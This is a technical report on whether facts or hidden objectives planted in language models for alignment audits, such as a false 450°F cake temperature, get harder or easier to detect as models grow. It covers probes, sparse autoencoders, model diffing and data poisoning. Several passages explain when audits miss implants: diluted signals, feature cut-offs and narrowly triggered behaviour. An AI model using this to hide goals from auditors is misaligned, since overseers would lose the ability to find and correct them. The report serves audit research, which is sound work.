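# Dilution versus Cleaner Representations: Whether Implanted Content Is Harder or Easier to Find in Larger Language Models

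## What an audit of implanted content looks for, and the two predictions about size

An alignment audit is an investigation of an AI model for objectives, beliefs or habits that ordinary testing has missed. The models discussed here are large language models, neural networks that predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text so far. Their behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters, and a "larger" model has more of them. An auditor can chat with the model and, given its parameters, can also inspect the numbers it computes while producing an answer. It is hard to judge whether such an inspection works on an ordinary model, because nobody knows what it should find.

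In an audit of implanted content, researchers first plant something in a model for auditors to find. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), a blog post from Anthropic, describes one such exercise. One group taught Claude 3.5 Haiku that the system that scores a chatbot's answers during training has 52 flaws, all of them invented (recipes, for instance, supposedly score higher if they contain chocolate). The group then trained the model to exploit most of these flaws and never to reveal why. Four other teams, who knew none of this, investigated the model. Three found the answer, and the fourth was the only one without access to the training data. Anthropic could grade the teams because the first group knew what it had planted.

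Implanted content is a fact, preference or behaviour that researchers train into a model so that they know what an audit should find. A model with implanted content is called a model organism, by analogy with the laboratory mouse, and a set of model organisms used to score auditing tools is a testbed. Researchers don't yet know how those scores change as models grow. The dilution prediction is that implanted content gets harder to find because it takes up a smaller share of a larger model's computation. The cleaner-representation prediction is that it gets easier to find because larger models keep their representations of different concepts further apart.

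### Planting a false fact about cakes

A model organism trained on false facts about baking recurs throughout this literature. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained models to treat 450°F as the normal oven temperature for a cake, when the usual figure is 350°F. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used a version with eight false facts. These facts are harmless and easy to check, and a model is unlikely to have learned them by accident.

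Slocum and colleagues implanted the false fact by synthetic document fine-tuning, or further training on generated documents that describe the content. They start with a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the false fact is true, including reasons and consequences. A language model proposes types of document that might exist in that world, such as textbooks and news articles, then comes up with ideas for particular documents, writes them and revises them. This usually produces 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, or about 20 million tokens in total. The researchers add an equal number of ordinary web pages and train the target model to predict the next token of the mixture, much as in its original training (pretraining). Although the documents are not written as conversations with a chatbot, the model also uses the false temperature in quite different tasks, such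 as writing code for a smart oven.

The dose varies between laboratories. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) uses 10,000 documents per fact for its standard fine-tuned models. Anyone comparing model organisms of different sizes has to check that the dose stayed the same.

Transcript distillation, the other common method, trains a model on conversations that demonstrate the behaviour, such as one where a user asks about oven settings and the assistant recommends 450°F. In *AuditBench*, a testbed of 56 organisms with 14 hidden behaviours between them, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used 3,000 demonstrations per behaviour plus 3,000 ordinary conversations. They trained only on the assistant's side of each conversation. Szablewski and colleagues built cake organisms with both methods.

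Either way, researchers often leave the original weights unchanged and train a LoRA adapter. If W is one of the model's weight matrices, the adapted model replaces it with W + BA, where B is tall and thin and A is short and wide. Their shared inner dimension r, the rank, limits how many independent directions the change can have. Slocum and colleagues and Sheshadri and colleagues both used rank 64. Slocum and colleagues also got strong implants at rank 1, the smallest possible, once they trained for ten passes over the documents instead of one.

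### What auditors measure

A model computes an activation, a vector of typically a few thousand numbers, at every layer for every token it reads. Most tools for looking inside a model start from activations.

A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on activations to detect one labelled property. It multiplies each number in the activation by a weight and adds up the results, and a high total counts as a yes. Slocum and colleagues trained a truth probe on 200 general-knowledge questions with true and false answers, then applied it to statements about the implanted facts to see whether it classified "450°F" as true. The LessWrong post *What happens when you train models on false facts* reports that true statements scored 0.94 and false ones 0.08 in an unmodified model with 3 billion parameters.

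Researchers usually measure a probe's quality by its AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. For example, ten true and ten false statements make a hundred true-false pairs. If the probe ranks the true statement higher in 93 of them, its AUROC is 0.93 and its probe error, 1 minus AUROC, is 0.07. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

If the scores of the two classes follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation σ and means a distance δ apart, then AUROC = Φ(δ / (σ√2)), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. A gap of one σ gives an AUROC of 0.76, two give 0.92 and three give 0.98. The formula doesn't depend on the overall length of the activation, so content that makes up a tiny part of an activation can still be easy to read if little else varies along the same direction.

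Unlike probes, sparse autoencoders don't need labels. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few entries from a long list of directions, called features. People work out what a feature stands for by looking at the texts on which it is most active. With the cake organism, an auditor would hope to see a feature for oven temperatures become active where nobody had mentioned ovens. In Anthropic's exercise, the best team used features to find the planted training data after 90 minutes of work by one researcher. Anthropic later found that an ordinary search of the training documents by meaning, with the same prompt, did equally well, which makes the result less impressive.

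Model diffing finds what training changed by comparing a model with its reference model, which is the same model before the implant. The auditor runs the same text through both and subtracts one set of activations from the other. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, averaged these differences over the first five tokens of 10,000 web texts and translated the average into words. For a small cake organism, the words included "Culinary" and "masterful", although the texts were random. The simplest translation method is the logit lens, which applies the model's own output matrix to an intermediate vector and lists the highest-scoring tokens. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, subtract the two models' output scores instead, so they don't need access to internal activations.

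Studies differ in what they count as "finding" the content. Minder and colleagues grade an auditor's answer from 1 to 5. Naming the topic, cake baking, earns a 2, and anything higher requires particulars such as the 450 degrees. Sheshadri and colleagues allow ten guesses and count the audit a success if any is right. A tool could keep finding the topic at every model size while losing the particulars, and the two measures would reflect that differently.

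An audit comparison also has to account for each organism's expression rate, which is how often it shows the implanted behaviour when given an occasion to. Szablewski and colleagues adjusted their training until most organisms with the same implant came within six percentage points of a common rate, since otherwise a tool might get credit for what a short chat would have revealed. Even at a single model size, though, organisms with equal expression rates can differ in how readable the implant is. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) describes two cake organisms that both express the behaviour about 71% of the time. Training damaged one of them so badly that it repeats itself in ordinary conversation, and the logit lens shows baking-related words less often in that one.

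### Three audit situations

How hard the auditor's job is depends on what the auditor starts with.

An audit is easiest when the auditor has labels for the content being sought. For example, someone who already suspects the oven temperature can write a hundred statements that fit 450°F and a hundred that fit 350°F. The auditor then trains a probe to distinguish the two sets and reports its AUROC. This can confirm an existing suspicion, but it doesn't help an auditor who has no idea what to look for.

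An auditor with a reference model doesn't need a specific suspicion to start from. Subtraction removes whatever the two models have in common, which is nearly everything after a short fine-tuning run, and the auditor has to describe what is left. A developer checking its own latest training run has a reference model, but an outsider who receives only the finished model does not.

An auditor with neither labels nor a reference model has to search. The automated investigator of Sheshadri and colleagues does this by chatting with the organism, using whatever extra tool the experiment allows, and writing up to 25,000 tokens of its own before it submits its ten guesses. Anthropic's teams found that a sample of the training data shortens the search a great deal, but the auditor still has to recognise the relevant documents.

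These situations should not be pooled when studying the effect of model size. A probe trained with labels can isolate a faint direction from the rest of the activation. Without labels, the tool has to rank the implant above everything else the model is computing, and a larger model may well be computing more. Implanted content could therefore become both easier to read and harder to find as models grow.

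### The dilution expectation

The argument for dilution runs as follows.

1. The change needed to implant a given fact stays about the same as models grow, or at least grows more slowly than the model does.
2. The implant therefore takes up a smaller share of a larger model.
3. Auditing tools pick content out by its prominence against everything else in the model, so a smaller share means a weaker signal.

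The first step is not obviously true, because researchers don't set the size of the change directly. They choose the documents, the adapter's rank and the learning rate, and training then moves the weights by whatever amount lowers the prediction error. The third step is plausible for a sparse autoencoder whose user reads only the most active features, but it is much weaker for model diffing, where the background cancels, and for a probe with plenty of labels.

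The second step is ambiguous, because a "share" of a model can mean a share of its parameters or a share of its activations. A square weight matrix of width d holds d² numbers and a rank-r adapter for it holds 2rd, so the adapter's share of the parameters is 2r/d. At rank 64, that is about 6% for a width of 2,048, which is typical of a model with 1 billion parameters, and about 1.6% for the 8,192 of Llama 3.3 70B, the open-weight model from Meta on which many organisms run. The share of activation is the length of the change that the implant makes to an activation, divided by the length of the whole activation. It need not follow the parameter count, since even a rank-1 adapter can change activations greatly in its single direction. Auditors who inspect activations are working with this second share, so a falling share of parameters is weak evidence for them unless the share of activation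 falls too.

"Dilution" has a third use in this field, unrelated to model size. Kocher and colleagues write that mixing pretraining data into the fine-tuning set dilutes the signal. Minder and colleagues varied the mixture from one part web text per ten parts synthetic documents to two parts per one, and found that traces faded as the web text increased. Mixing is meant to make the models more realistic. Cloud and Slocum (2025), in *Narrow finetuning is different*, report that models trained only on documents about a false fact brought it up in barely related conversations, which made them too easy as audit targets. Because these experiments compare training sets at a fixed model size, they show that an implant can be made fainter but provide no evidence that a larger model makes it fainter.

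### The cleaner-representation expectation

The opposing argument also has three steps.

1. Larger models represent concepts more linearly and more separably than smaller ones.
2. Content implanted by a short fine-tuning run takes the same form as concepts learned in pretraining, and so shares in the improvement.
3. The auditor's tool can make use of that separability.

Researchers can test the first step without implanting anything, by training the same probe on models of several sizes. Testing the second requires implants, because a hastily trained adapter might store the oven temperature differently from ordinary knowledge, making it either more or less conspicuous. The third step follows almost automatically for an auditor with labels, because a probe measures separability. It may not hold for an auditor who has to search, because even a sharply defined direction for "cakes bake at 450°F"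 is of little use to someone who has no reason to look along it.

The two arguments conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because an implant might occupy a smaller share of a larger model and still stand out more sharply along its own direction. For an auditor with labels, the implant becomes harder or easier to find depending on whether δ/σ in the AUROC formula falls or rises with model size. Neither a shrinking share nor better separation of other concepts is enough to show which happens. The formula does not apply directly to an auditor without labels, whose results depend on how the tool ranks its candidates.

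### Why size matters for testbeds

Most testbeds use models that a research group can afford to train many times. Szablewski and colleagues worked with models of about 1 billion parameters, Minder and colleagues with models of 1 to 32 billion, and Sheshadri and colleagues with Llama 3.3 70B and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. This report calls models of roughly 7 to 70 billion parameters mid-size. The commercial models that most need auditing are larger, though their developers rarely publish parameter counts.

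If the dilution prediction is right, a tool that reliably exposes the cake organism at 1 billion parameters could miss the same implant in a commercial model, and a clean audit would be falsely reassuring. If the cleaner-representation prediction is right, testbed scores are closer to a lower bound on the tool's performance in larger models, and developers could trust those scores more than they now have reason to.

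Size is also an imperfect measure of capability. *Did you lie?* (2026) points out that many existing organisms run on Llama 3.3 70B, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranks as less capable than Qwen 3.5 2B Reasoning, which has about a thirty-fifth as many parameters. A trend that follows parameter count within one model family might follow something else across families, such as the amount or quality of training.

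## Why implanted content might be diluted in a larger model

The first argument for dilution is that an adapter of fixed rank makes up a smaller share of the parameters in a wider model. The share is 2r/d for rank r and width d, so at rank 64 it falls from 6.25% at a width of 2,048 to 2.5% at 5,120 and 1.6% at 8,192. If an implant's visibility were proportional to this share, the false oven temperature would be a quarter as visible in the widest of these models as in the narrowest.

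Real weight matrices are not all square, but an adapter of fixed rank still makes up a smaller share of the parameters in larger ordinary (dense) models of one family. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) report in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* that a rank-64 adapter's share is 4.40% for Qwen3-4B and 3.07% for Qwen3-8B. The trend breaks down in mixture-of-experts models, where each layer contains many small networks (experts) and sends each token through only a few of them. Every expert's matrices get their own adapter, and an adapter takes up a larger share of a small matrix. In their experiments at the same rank, the share of parameters trained rose from 8.4% in a 30-billion-parameter model of this kind to 11.2% in one with 80 billion.

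An implant doesn't have to fill its adapter, either. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) trained adapters to memorise random tokens, which have no patterns to learn, so an adapter can predict them better than chance only by storing information about them. On the small model that the researchers trained longest, the adapters held 2 to 3.4 bits per trainable parameter, depending on the rank and on which matrices they modified. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret*, a rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has 3 million parameters. At 2 bits each, these could hold 6 million bits. A thousand-token description of the false cake world, stored word for word from Llama 3's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, takes 17,000 bits, so even the smallest adapter could hold it 350 times over. Tan and colleagues tested nothing larger than 1.5 billion parameters,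 so this estimate is an extrapolation, but the margin is wide, and the estimate is consistent with the strong rank-1 implants that Slocum and colleagues produced.

Adapters have limited capacity. *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (2026) reports that recall drops as an adapter stores more items, and drops sooner at low ranks. A model organism with one false fact, or even eight, is probably far from that limit. *Understanding LoRA Update Complexity Through Stable Rank* adds that trained adapters often have a much lower stable rank than their nominal rank. Stable rank is the sum of a matrix's squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value, and it roughly counts the directions that contribute substantially to the matrix. Most of the change made by a rank-64 adapter may therefore lie in a few directions. The adapter's parameter count sets only an upper limit on the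 complexity of the change that auditors have to find.

### How much has to change

The dilution argument assumes that the change needed for an implant stays about the same as models grow. Research on the "intrinsic dimension" of fine-tuning suggests that it may even shrink.

Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, measured how few numbers fine-tuning has to adjust. They froze the pretrained weights θ₀ and set the new weights to θ₀ + Pz, where z is a list of k trainable numbers and P is a fixed random map from z to all the model's parameters. The intrinsic dimension is the smallest k that reaches 90% of the score from ordinary fine-tuning. They tested this on judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, a task with about 3,700 training examples. Fine-tuning required 896 numbers for RoBERTa-Base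 and 207 for the larger RoBERTa-Large. For BERT, an older model, it required 1,608 for the Base version and 1,037 for the Large.

Aghajanyan and colleagues found the same downward trend across eight model families, but the families differed in pretraining as well as size. The researchers said they could not afford to vary size while holding pretraining fixed. They also found that intrinsic dimension falls as pretraining goes on, so a lower dimension may reflect better training rather than larger size. The result also depended on the method. The figures above come from a method that scales the change separately in each layer, with the scaling learned in training. Without this scaling, BERT-Large needed more numbers than BERT-Base (2,493 against 1,861).

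*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen2.5-Instruct models of different sizes, coming closer to the experiment that was too expensive in 2020. It used an adapter that can shrink to a single trainable number shared by all layers. With 13 trained parameters, the 7-billion-parameter model solved 91% of a set of school maths problems. Larger models needed fewer trained parameters, in absolute terms, to reach 95% of their best performance.

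It is unclear how far this applies to false facts. Morris and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct answers, and found that supervised training needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to do as well. Synthetic document fine-tuning and transcript distillation are both supervised. They also suggest that the model may already have known the mathematics, so training only had to change its style of answering. A model that has learned to bake at 350°F would instead have to learn the false temperature of 450°F as new content.

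Evidence from supervised training points the same way, though the effects are smaller. O'Neill and colleagues compared rank-64 adapters with full fine-tuning on four commercial datasets and found that the adapters' disadvantage in prediction loss shrank from 0.008 nats at 0.6 billion parameters to 0.003 at 32 billion. The benefit of extra data hardly depended on model size. Going from 5,000 to 15,000 examples cut the loss by about 20% on one dataset and 8% on another, whether the model had 4, 8 or 14 billion parameters. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that the number of examples needed to implant a behaviour stayed nearly constant from 600 million to 13 billion parameters.

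This evidence supports the first step of the dilution argument, but it doesn't show that the implant gets fainter, because a change that takes few numbers to specify can still move activations a long way. Concentrating the shift in fewer directions may even make it easier for an auditor to find. If a shift of total length S is spread evenly over k directions, the shift along each is S/√k, so spreading it over 100 directions makes it ten times fainter along each one than if it were all along a single direction. However, a low intrinsic dimension doesn't guarantee that activations shift in few directions, since one trained number that acts on every layer can change them in many directions at once.

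### Averaging over many prompts

Even if a shift does get smaller in a larger model, it may remain easy to detect. Suppose an auditor picks a direction and measures how far each prompt's activation extends along it. Over ordinary prompts, these readings have a standard deviation of σ, and the implant raises them by 0.05σ on average. A probe that used this shift to classify single prompts would have an AUROC of 0.514, barely better than chance. But the average of n independent readings has a standard deviation of only σ/√n. With 10,000 prompts that is 0.01σ, so the shift is five times the standard deviation of the average.

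In general, the signal is z = ε√n, where ε is the shift in units of σ and n is the number of prompts. If a larger model dilutes the shift fourfold, to 0.0125σ, the same 10,000 prompts give a signal of only 1.25 sigma. To get back to five sigma, the auditor only has to run the model on 16 times as many prompts, or 160,000.

An auditor who doesn't know the right direction has to try many, and some will look promising by chance. Among M independent directions with no signal, the highest reading is about √(2 ln M) sigma, which is 4.3 for 10,000 candidates and 5.3 for a million. The five-sigma signal exceeds the first threshold but falls just short of the second. The threshold rises slowly, so testing a hundred times as many candidates requires only one and a half times as many prompts.

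This assumes that the list contains the implant's direction, or one close to it. Without a list, the auditor can test only whether the average activation has moved in any direction, and noise from every dimension makes the shift harder to detect. If the noise is the same in all directions, detecting the 0.05σ shift at five sigma takes about 5√(2d)/0.05² prompts, where d is the model's width. That is 128,000 prompts at a width of 2,048 and 256,000 at 8,192. The same shift is therefore harder to detect in a wider model, although quadrupling the width only doubles the number of prompts needed.

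The auditor also needs to know the average from before the implant. A reference model provides this, and subtracting its readings on the same prompts also reduces the noise. If the two models' readings have a correlation of 0.99 and equal spread, the difference between them has a standard deviation of only 0.14σ, so the auditor needs 200 prompts for a five-sigma result instead of 10,000.

These calculations cover only the statistical part of an audit. Fine-tuning also moves the average along many directions for reasons unrelated to the implant, such as the style of the training documents. With enough prompts, all of these shifts become statistically significant, and the auditor still has to work out which one concerns ovens. This is easier when the implant's shift is large relative to the others. It can be large enough to find even among many other changes. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly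 Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, auditors did about as well when the reference was the base model, although the difference then also included everything the model had learned in becoming a chatbot.

### Why the shift may not shrink

Researchers usually train an implant until the behaviour appears, so it must have some minimum effect on the output. Suppose the original model gives the true temperature, 350°F, a probability of 99% and 450°F a probability of 1%, and training swaps these probabilities. The gap between the two answers' output scores has to change by 2 ln 99, or about 9.2, whether the model has 1 billion parameters or 70 billion. The model computes each score by multiplying its final activation by a vector for that answer, so the activation has to move far enough to produce that change. A larger model may give the true temperature a higher probability to begin with.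 If it starts at 99.9%, the gap has to change by about 11.5 to reach the same end point.

That floor applies only when someone asks about cakes. Activations need not change on a text about tax law, so an auditor who averages over unrelated text depends on the implant affecting activations there too. If researchers fix the number of training documents instead of training to a target strength, the strength of the behaviour may also vary with model size.

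There is also a theoretical reason to expect the shift not to shrink in wider models. In *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning*, Chen, Villar and Hayou (2026) calculated how a model's width affects the change a LoRA adapter makes to a layer's output. Usually, the adapter's matrix A starts random and B starts at zero. Each training step then changes each entry of the output by an amount that scales as the larger of ηαr and η²αrd, where η is the learning rate, α is a constant that multiplies the adapter, r is the adapter's rank and d is the model's width. At a fixed rank and learning rate, the first term doesn't depend on width and the second grows with it. If A starts at zero and B starts random, both terms grow with width.

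Wider models risk changing too much. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend lowering the learning rate in proportion to 1/√d as the width d grows, in the usual setup. This keeps the change in each activation entry about the same size at every width. In their analysis, the entries of the incoming activation also keep their size, so the adapter can change activations by a constant proportion while its share of the parameters falls as 1/d.

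The proof covers a simplified case with one adapted layer, one training example and a stripped-down optimiser. Experimental results seem compatible with it. O'Neill and colleagues found that the best learning rate for LoRA stayed at about 0.001 from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Width grows fivefold over that range, so the 1/√d rule predicts that the best rate falls by a little more than half. That would be hard to see because the researchers tried learning rates in roughly threefold steps. At the highest rate they tried, the larger models became unstable first, as one would expect if the same learning rate produces bigger changes in wider models. The two studies give reasons to doubt that the shift caused by an implanted fact shrinks in larger models, but neither measured that shift.

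### Interference from other content

How visible implanted content is also depends on how much other features interfere with it, and a wider model may have less interference along any one direction. Language models represent more concepts, or features, than they have dimensions, which is called superposition. The features' directions can't all be at right angles, so each active feature adds a little to the readings along the others.

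For two random directions in d dimensions, the overlap (the inner product of two vectors of length 1) averages zero and has a standard deviation of 1/√d. That is 0.022 at a width of 2,048 and 0.011 at 8,192. If k unrelated features of equal strength are active at once, their combined noise is √(k/d) times that strength. With 100 active features, the noise is 0.22 at the smaller width and 0.11 at the larger. An implanted feature as strong as the rest would stand 4.5 standard deviations above the background in the narrower model and 9 in the wider one. The implant could therefore lose half its relative strength as the width quadruples and still be just as visible.

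The larger model's advantage depends on k staying the same. If a model with four times the width also has four times as many features active at once, the noise is back at 0.22 and the advantage disappears. A more capable model may well represent more about its input text, but how much more can't be determined from the geometry alone.

The main evidence that overlaps fall with width comes from Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*. They studied a toy model that compresses many features into fewer dimensions and then reconstructs them, as well as four families of real language models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. In the language models, they treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and compared the vectors that the output layer assigns to them. The mean squared overlap fell roughly as 1/d, where d is the width, as it would for random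 directions. But *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that the geometric argument assumes features point about equally in all directions, and that the measurements concern the output layer. They are therefore weak evidence about the middle layers, where many auditing tools work.

An implant might also not benefit from the smaller overlaps in a wider model. In the toy model of Liu and colleagues, common features get strong representations with small overlaps, but a model of width d has room for only about d²/2 of them (2 million at a width of 2,048 and 34 million at 8,192). Rarer features get weaker representations, and their overlaps can stay large as the width grows. An implanted false fact is rare in the world's text but very common in its own fine-tuning set, so it is unclear which group it would join.

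*Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) studies the same kind of toy model and finds a critical width below which some features get no appreciable representation. Above that width, every feature is represented and the error falls in inverse proportion to the width. The error also grows roughly with the square of the number of active features. Liu and colleagues found that it grows only in proportion to that number, but in both cases interference increases as more features are active.

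Two further findings limit the argument. Liu and colleagues note that between 70 and 700 billion parameters, developers have mostly added layers instead of width. The 1/√d formula doesn't depend on the number of layers, so the gain from width may run out at about the size of the largest testbeds. Real activations are also spread very unevenly. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) estimates that on classification and multiple-choice tasks, activations vary along only about 5 to 38 dimensions in models 768 to 4,096 wide, whatever the model's size. (This intrinsic dimension is different from the number of parameters that fine-tuning needs.) The activations may lie on a curved surface, so they can still extend in many more directions overall. But if most of the variation falls along a few directions, an implant along one of them faces much more noise than the formula predicts,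 and an implant elsewhere faces less.

### Where dilution remains a problem

An auditor without a reference model can't use most of the averaging argument. Suppose the average reading along a "cake" direction is 0.31σ, and the implant contributed 0.05σ of that. The reading was 0.26σ before the implant, but the auditor can't know that, and averaging over more prompts only makes the estimate of 0.31σ more precise. The auditor then has to distinguish the implant from everything else a larger model represents. This can reasonably be called dilution, even if the implant shifts the reading by exactly as much as it would in a smaller model.

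Some tools discard weak signals before anyone can average them. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong et al., 2026) describes this problem for crosscoders, which are sparse autoencoders trained on two models at once so that one list of features describes both. A crosscoder learns to reconstruct activations from a limited number of active features. Features that both models use often improve the reconstruction most, so they make up nearly all of the active features. A feature specific to a narrow fine-tuning run is rare and small, so it is seldom among them.

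Discarding readings below a cut-off can remove most of a weak signal. Suppose a tool records a feature only when its reading is more than 3σ above average. Among 10,000 prompts without an implant, about 13.5 pass by chance. If an implant shifts the readings up by 0.05σ, the expected number rises to 15.9, which is well within random variation. The full readings contain a five-sigma signal, but the cut-off reduces it to about 0.65 sigma. The auditor would need roughly 60 times as many prompts to make up for the loss. If a larger model has more strong features but the tool records the same number of them, the cut-off rises and the loss gets worse.

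Kassem and colleagues got around the problem by training the crosscoder to also reproduce the difference between the two models' activations, using only a reserved set of features. In ten model organisms of 1 to 9 billion parameters, including one trained on the false cake facts, this version found features that changed the implanted behaviour when the researchers strengthened or suppressed them. It did about as well as simply averaging activation differences. The weak signal was evidently still detectable with a suitable tool, but this method requires a reference model. The organisms also differed in model family and behaviour as well as size, so the results don't show whether the original problem gets worse as models grow.

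Rarely triggered behaviours are hard to find even with a reference model and full readings. An average shift of 0.05σ could come from a shift of 2σ on one prompt in 40. If the same 2σ shift occurs on only one prompt in 1,000, the average shift is 0.002σ, and a five-sigma detection takes 6.25 million random prompts, whereas an auditor who already suspects the right topic and asks only about it needs seven prompts. Model size matters here if larger models are better at confining an implant to its trigger. A small model that has learned the false oven temperature may show traces of it in any text about food, while a larger one might show it only in answers to questions about baking cakes. Random prompts would then reveal less about the larger model, even though it represents the fact just as clearly when the fact comes up.

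## Evidence that larger models represent concepts more separably

The cleaner-representation prediction is based on the claim that linear probes can read ordinary concepts more easily in larger models. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, made this claim about truth after comparing Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They recorded each model's activations on short statements and plotted the activations along the two directions in which they varied most.

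Marks and Tegmark compared how models of three sizes represent two sets of statements, "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y". In the 7-billion-parameter model, the statements clustered by surface details, such as whether the word "eighty" appeared. In the 13-billion model, true statements separated from false ones in both sets, but in opposite directions, so a probe trained on one set would have ranked false statements above true ones in the other. In the 70-billion model, a single direction separated true from false in both sets. They concluded that larger models represent more abstract concepts, possibly including truth.

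They also warn that such a direction may represent something that only correlates with truth, such as how closely two terms are associated. Beijing and China are closely associated, but "Beijing is in China" is true and "Beijing is not in China" is false. A probe that detects association would therefore work on affirmative statements like the first and fail on negated ones like the second.

In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) suggest that models develop a truth direction because false statements tend to occur together. In a collection of annotated news articles, two events from the same article were both certainly false about twice as often as chance would predict. A model that recognises one false claim can therefore predict the next claim better.

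To see how this might work, Ravfogel and colleagues trained a one-layer model on sequences of two subjects, each followed by an attribute. The attributes in each sequence were either both correct or both random. The model memorised the correct pairs within 1,000 training batches, but a direction separating true from false sequences appeared only after about 7,500. The direction arises because the model retrieves the attribute it has stored for a subject and adds it, with opposite sign, to the attribute in the text. If the two match, they largely cancel and leave a shorter vector. The model then rescales the vector to a fixed length, which turns the difference in length into a difference in direction that a linear probe can read.

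The benefit of this extra step equals the binary entropy of the share of true sequences, which is one bit per prediction if half the sequences are true but only 0.08 bits if 99% are, as in the main experiment. Larger models may be better at picking up such small gains, which would explain why the truth direction gets clearer with size, but Ravfogel and colleagues did not test this. They present their mechanism as one of several that could produce a truth direction. If it operates in real models, a successful implant of the 450°F oven temperature should need no truth direction of its own, because the existing comparison would classify the new temperature as true once the model had stored it.

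### Scaling laws for probe error

In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) measured how probe error changes with model size and the number of labelled examples. They built six datasets, each with up to a million labels, because probes on existing public datasets either did well with very few labels or were still improving when the labels ran out.

Every example has a twin that differs only in the words that decide the label. In the truth dataset, "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army" is true, and its false twin has "United States Marine Corps" instead, which is the right answer for somebody else. The other datasets concern these questions:

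- whether an assistant is agreeing with a user's false claim
- whether some content violates a particular policy clause
- whether a request is harmful
- whether a request is harmful when it sits inside a jailbreak, a text that pushes the model to comply
- whether a request is harmful when it sits inside material that an AI agent reads, such as an email or a web page

Wu and Wei trained two types of probe on 20 base models (models without chat training) from five families, using between 32 and a million labels, and tested each probe on 36,000 other examples. The single-layer probe reads one layer at the last token. The all-layer probe reads every layer at every token and takes the highest smoothed score. On the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the single-layer probe has 3,584 weights and the all-layer probe has 100,352. The results below are for the all-layer probe unless stated otherwise.

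With a million labels, the probe error on truth fell from 0.18 in the smallest Qwen2.5 model (0.5 billion parameters) to 0.056 in the largest (72 billion). A power law fits the seven models:

E(N) = A·N^(−α), with A = 0.15 and α = 0.22,

where N is the number of parameters in billions. Doubling the size cuts the error by about 14%, and a tenfold increase cuts it by about 40%. No model was more than 0.012 from the curve. If the scores of true and false statements follow normal distributions, the gap between their means grew from 1.3 to 2.2 standard deviations. This is the ratio δ/σ on which an auditor with labels depends, and for naturally learned truth it rises with size.

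With fewer labels, the error lies somewhere between chance (0.5) and this floor. Wu and Wei describe it with a second law:

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) · B / (B + D√N), with B = 3,400,

where D is the number of labels. The fraction on the right is the share of the distance from chance to the floor that remains. It starts at 1 and drops to one half when D equals B/√N, so larger models need fewer labels to get halfway.

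For example, with 1,000 labels and a model with 7 billion parameters, the floor is 0.098 and the remaining fraction is 3,400 / (3,400 + 2,650), or 0.562. The error is therefore 0.098 + 0.402 × 0.562, or about 0.32. At 72 billion parameters, the floor is 0.058 and the remaining fraction is 0.286, so the error is about 0.18. If both models represent the implanted fact as they represent ordinary truths, the same 1,000 statements about baking temperatures would produce a poor probe in the smaller model and a fairly useful one in the larger.

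The second law is only approximate. Across the 70 Qwen2.5 measurements on truth, its root-mean-square error is 0.030 and its largest error is 0.115. The table compares the number of labels each model needed to get halfway with the number the law predicts.

| Qwen2.5 model | Activation width | Labels to get halfway, fitted to each model | Labels to get halfway, from the law | Labels to reach an error of 0.15 |
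|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 896 | 8,200 | 4,900 | not reached with a million |
| 1.5B | 1,536 | 2,000 | 2,800 | 200,000 |
| 3B | 2,048 | 980 | 1,900 | 8,500 |
| 7B | 3,584 | 2,100 | 1,200 | 16,000 |
| 14B | 5,120 | 850 | 890 | 3,700 |
| 32B | 5,120 | 1,400 | 600 | 6,800 |
| 72B | 8,192 | 240 | 400 | 790 |

The law overestimates the error of the largest model, which reached 0.15 with 790 labels. If the worked example uses each model's own halfway point instead of the one the law predicts, the smaller model's error rises from 0.32 to about 0.37 and the larger model's falls from 0.18 to about 0.14. At this number of labels, the larger model's real advantage is probably greater than the law predicts.

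The improvement is also uneven. The 7-billion-parameter model needed about twice as many labels as the 3-billion one, and the 32-billion model needed more than the 14-billion one. When Wu and Wei fitted the first law to two neighbouring sizes at a time, α ranged from −0.08 to 0.57, so one pair showed the error rising with size. With four neighbouring sizes, spanning roughly a factor of ten or more, α stayed between 0.17 and 0.25. An experiment that implants the cake facts in only two similar sizes could therefore show the trend in the wrong direction.

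### How general the trend is

The trend holds beyond Qwen2.5 and truth. Probe error fell with size in all 30 combinations of task and model family, for both types of probe. But the rate varied widely. On truth, doubling model size cut the error by 24% in Qwen3.5, 21% in Gemma-4, 11% in OLMo-3 and only 7% in Ministral-3. Some of these families have few sizes, so their rates are uncertain.

Across all 30 combinations, α ranged from 0.04 to 0.63. At 0.04, a model ten times larger has 9% less probe error, and at 0.63 it has 77% less. Where an implanted fact would fall in that range is hard to predict, so even if implants follow the same kind of law, the improvement could be too small for an auditor to notice.

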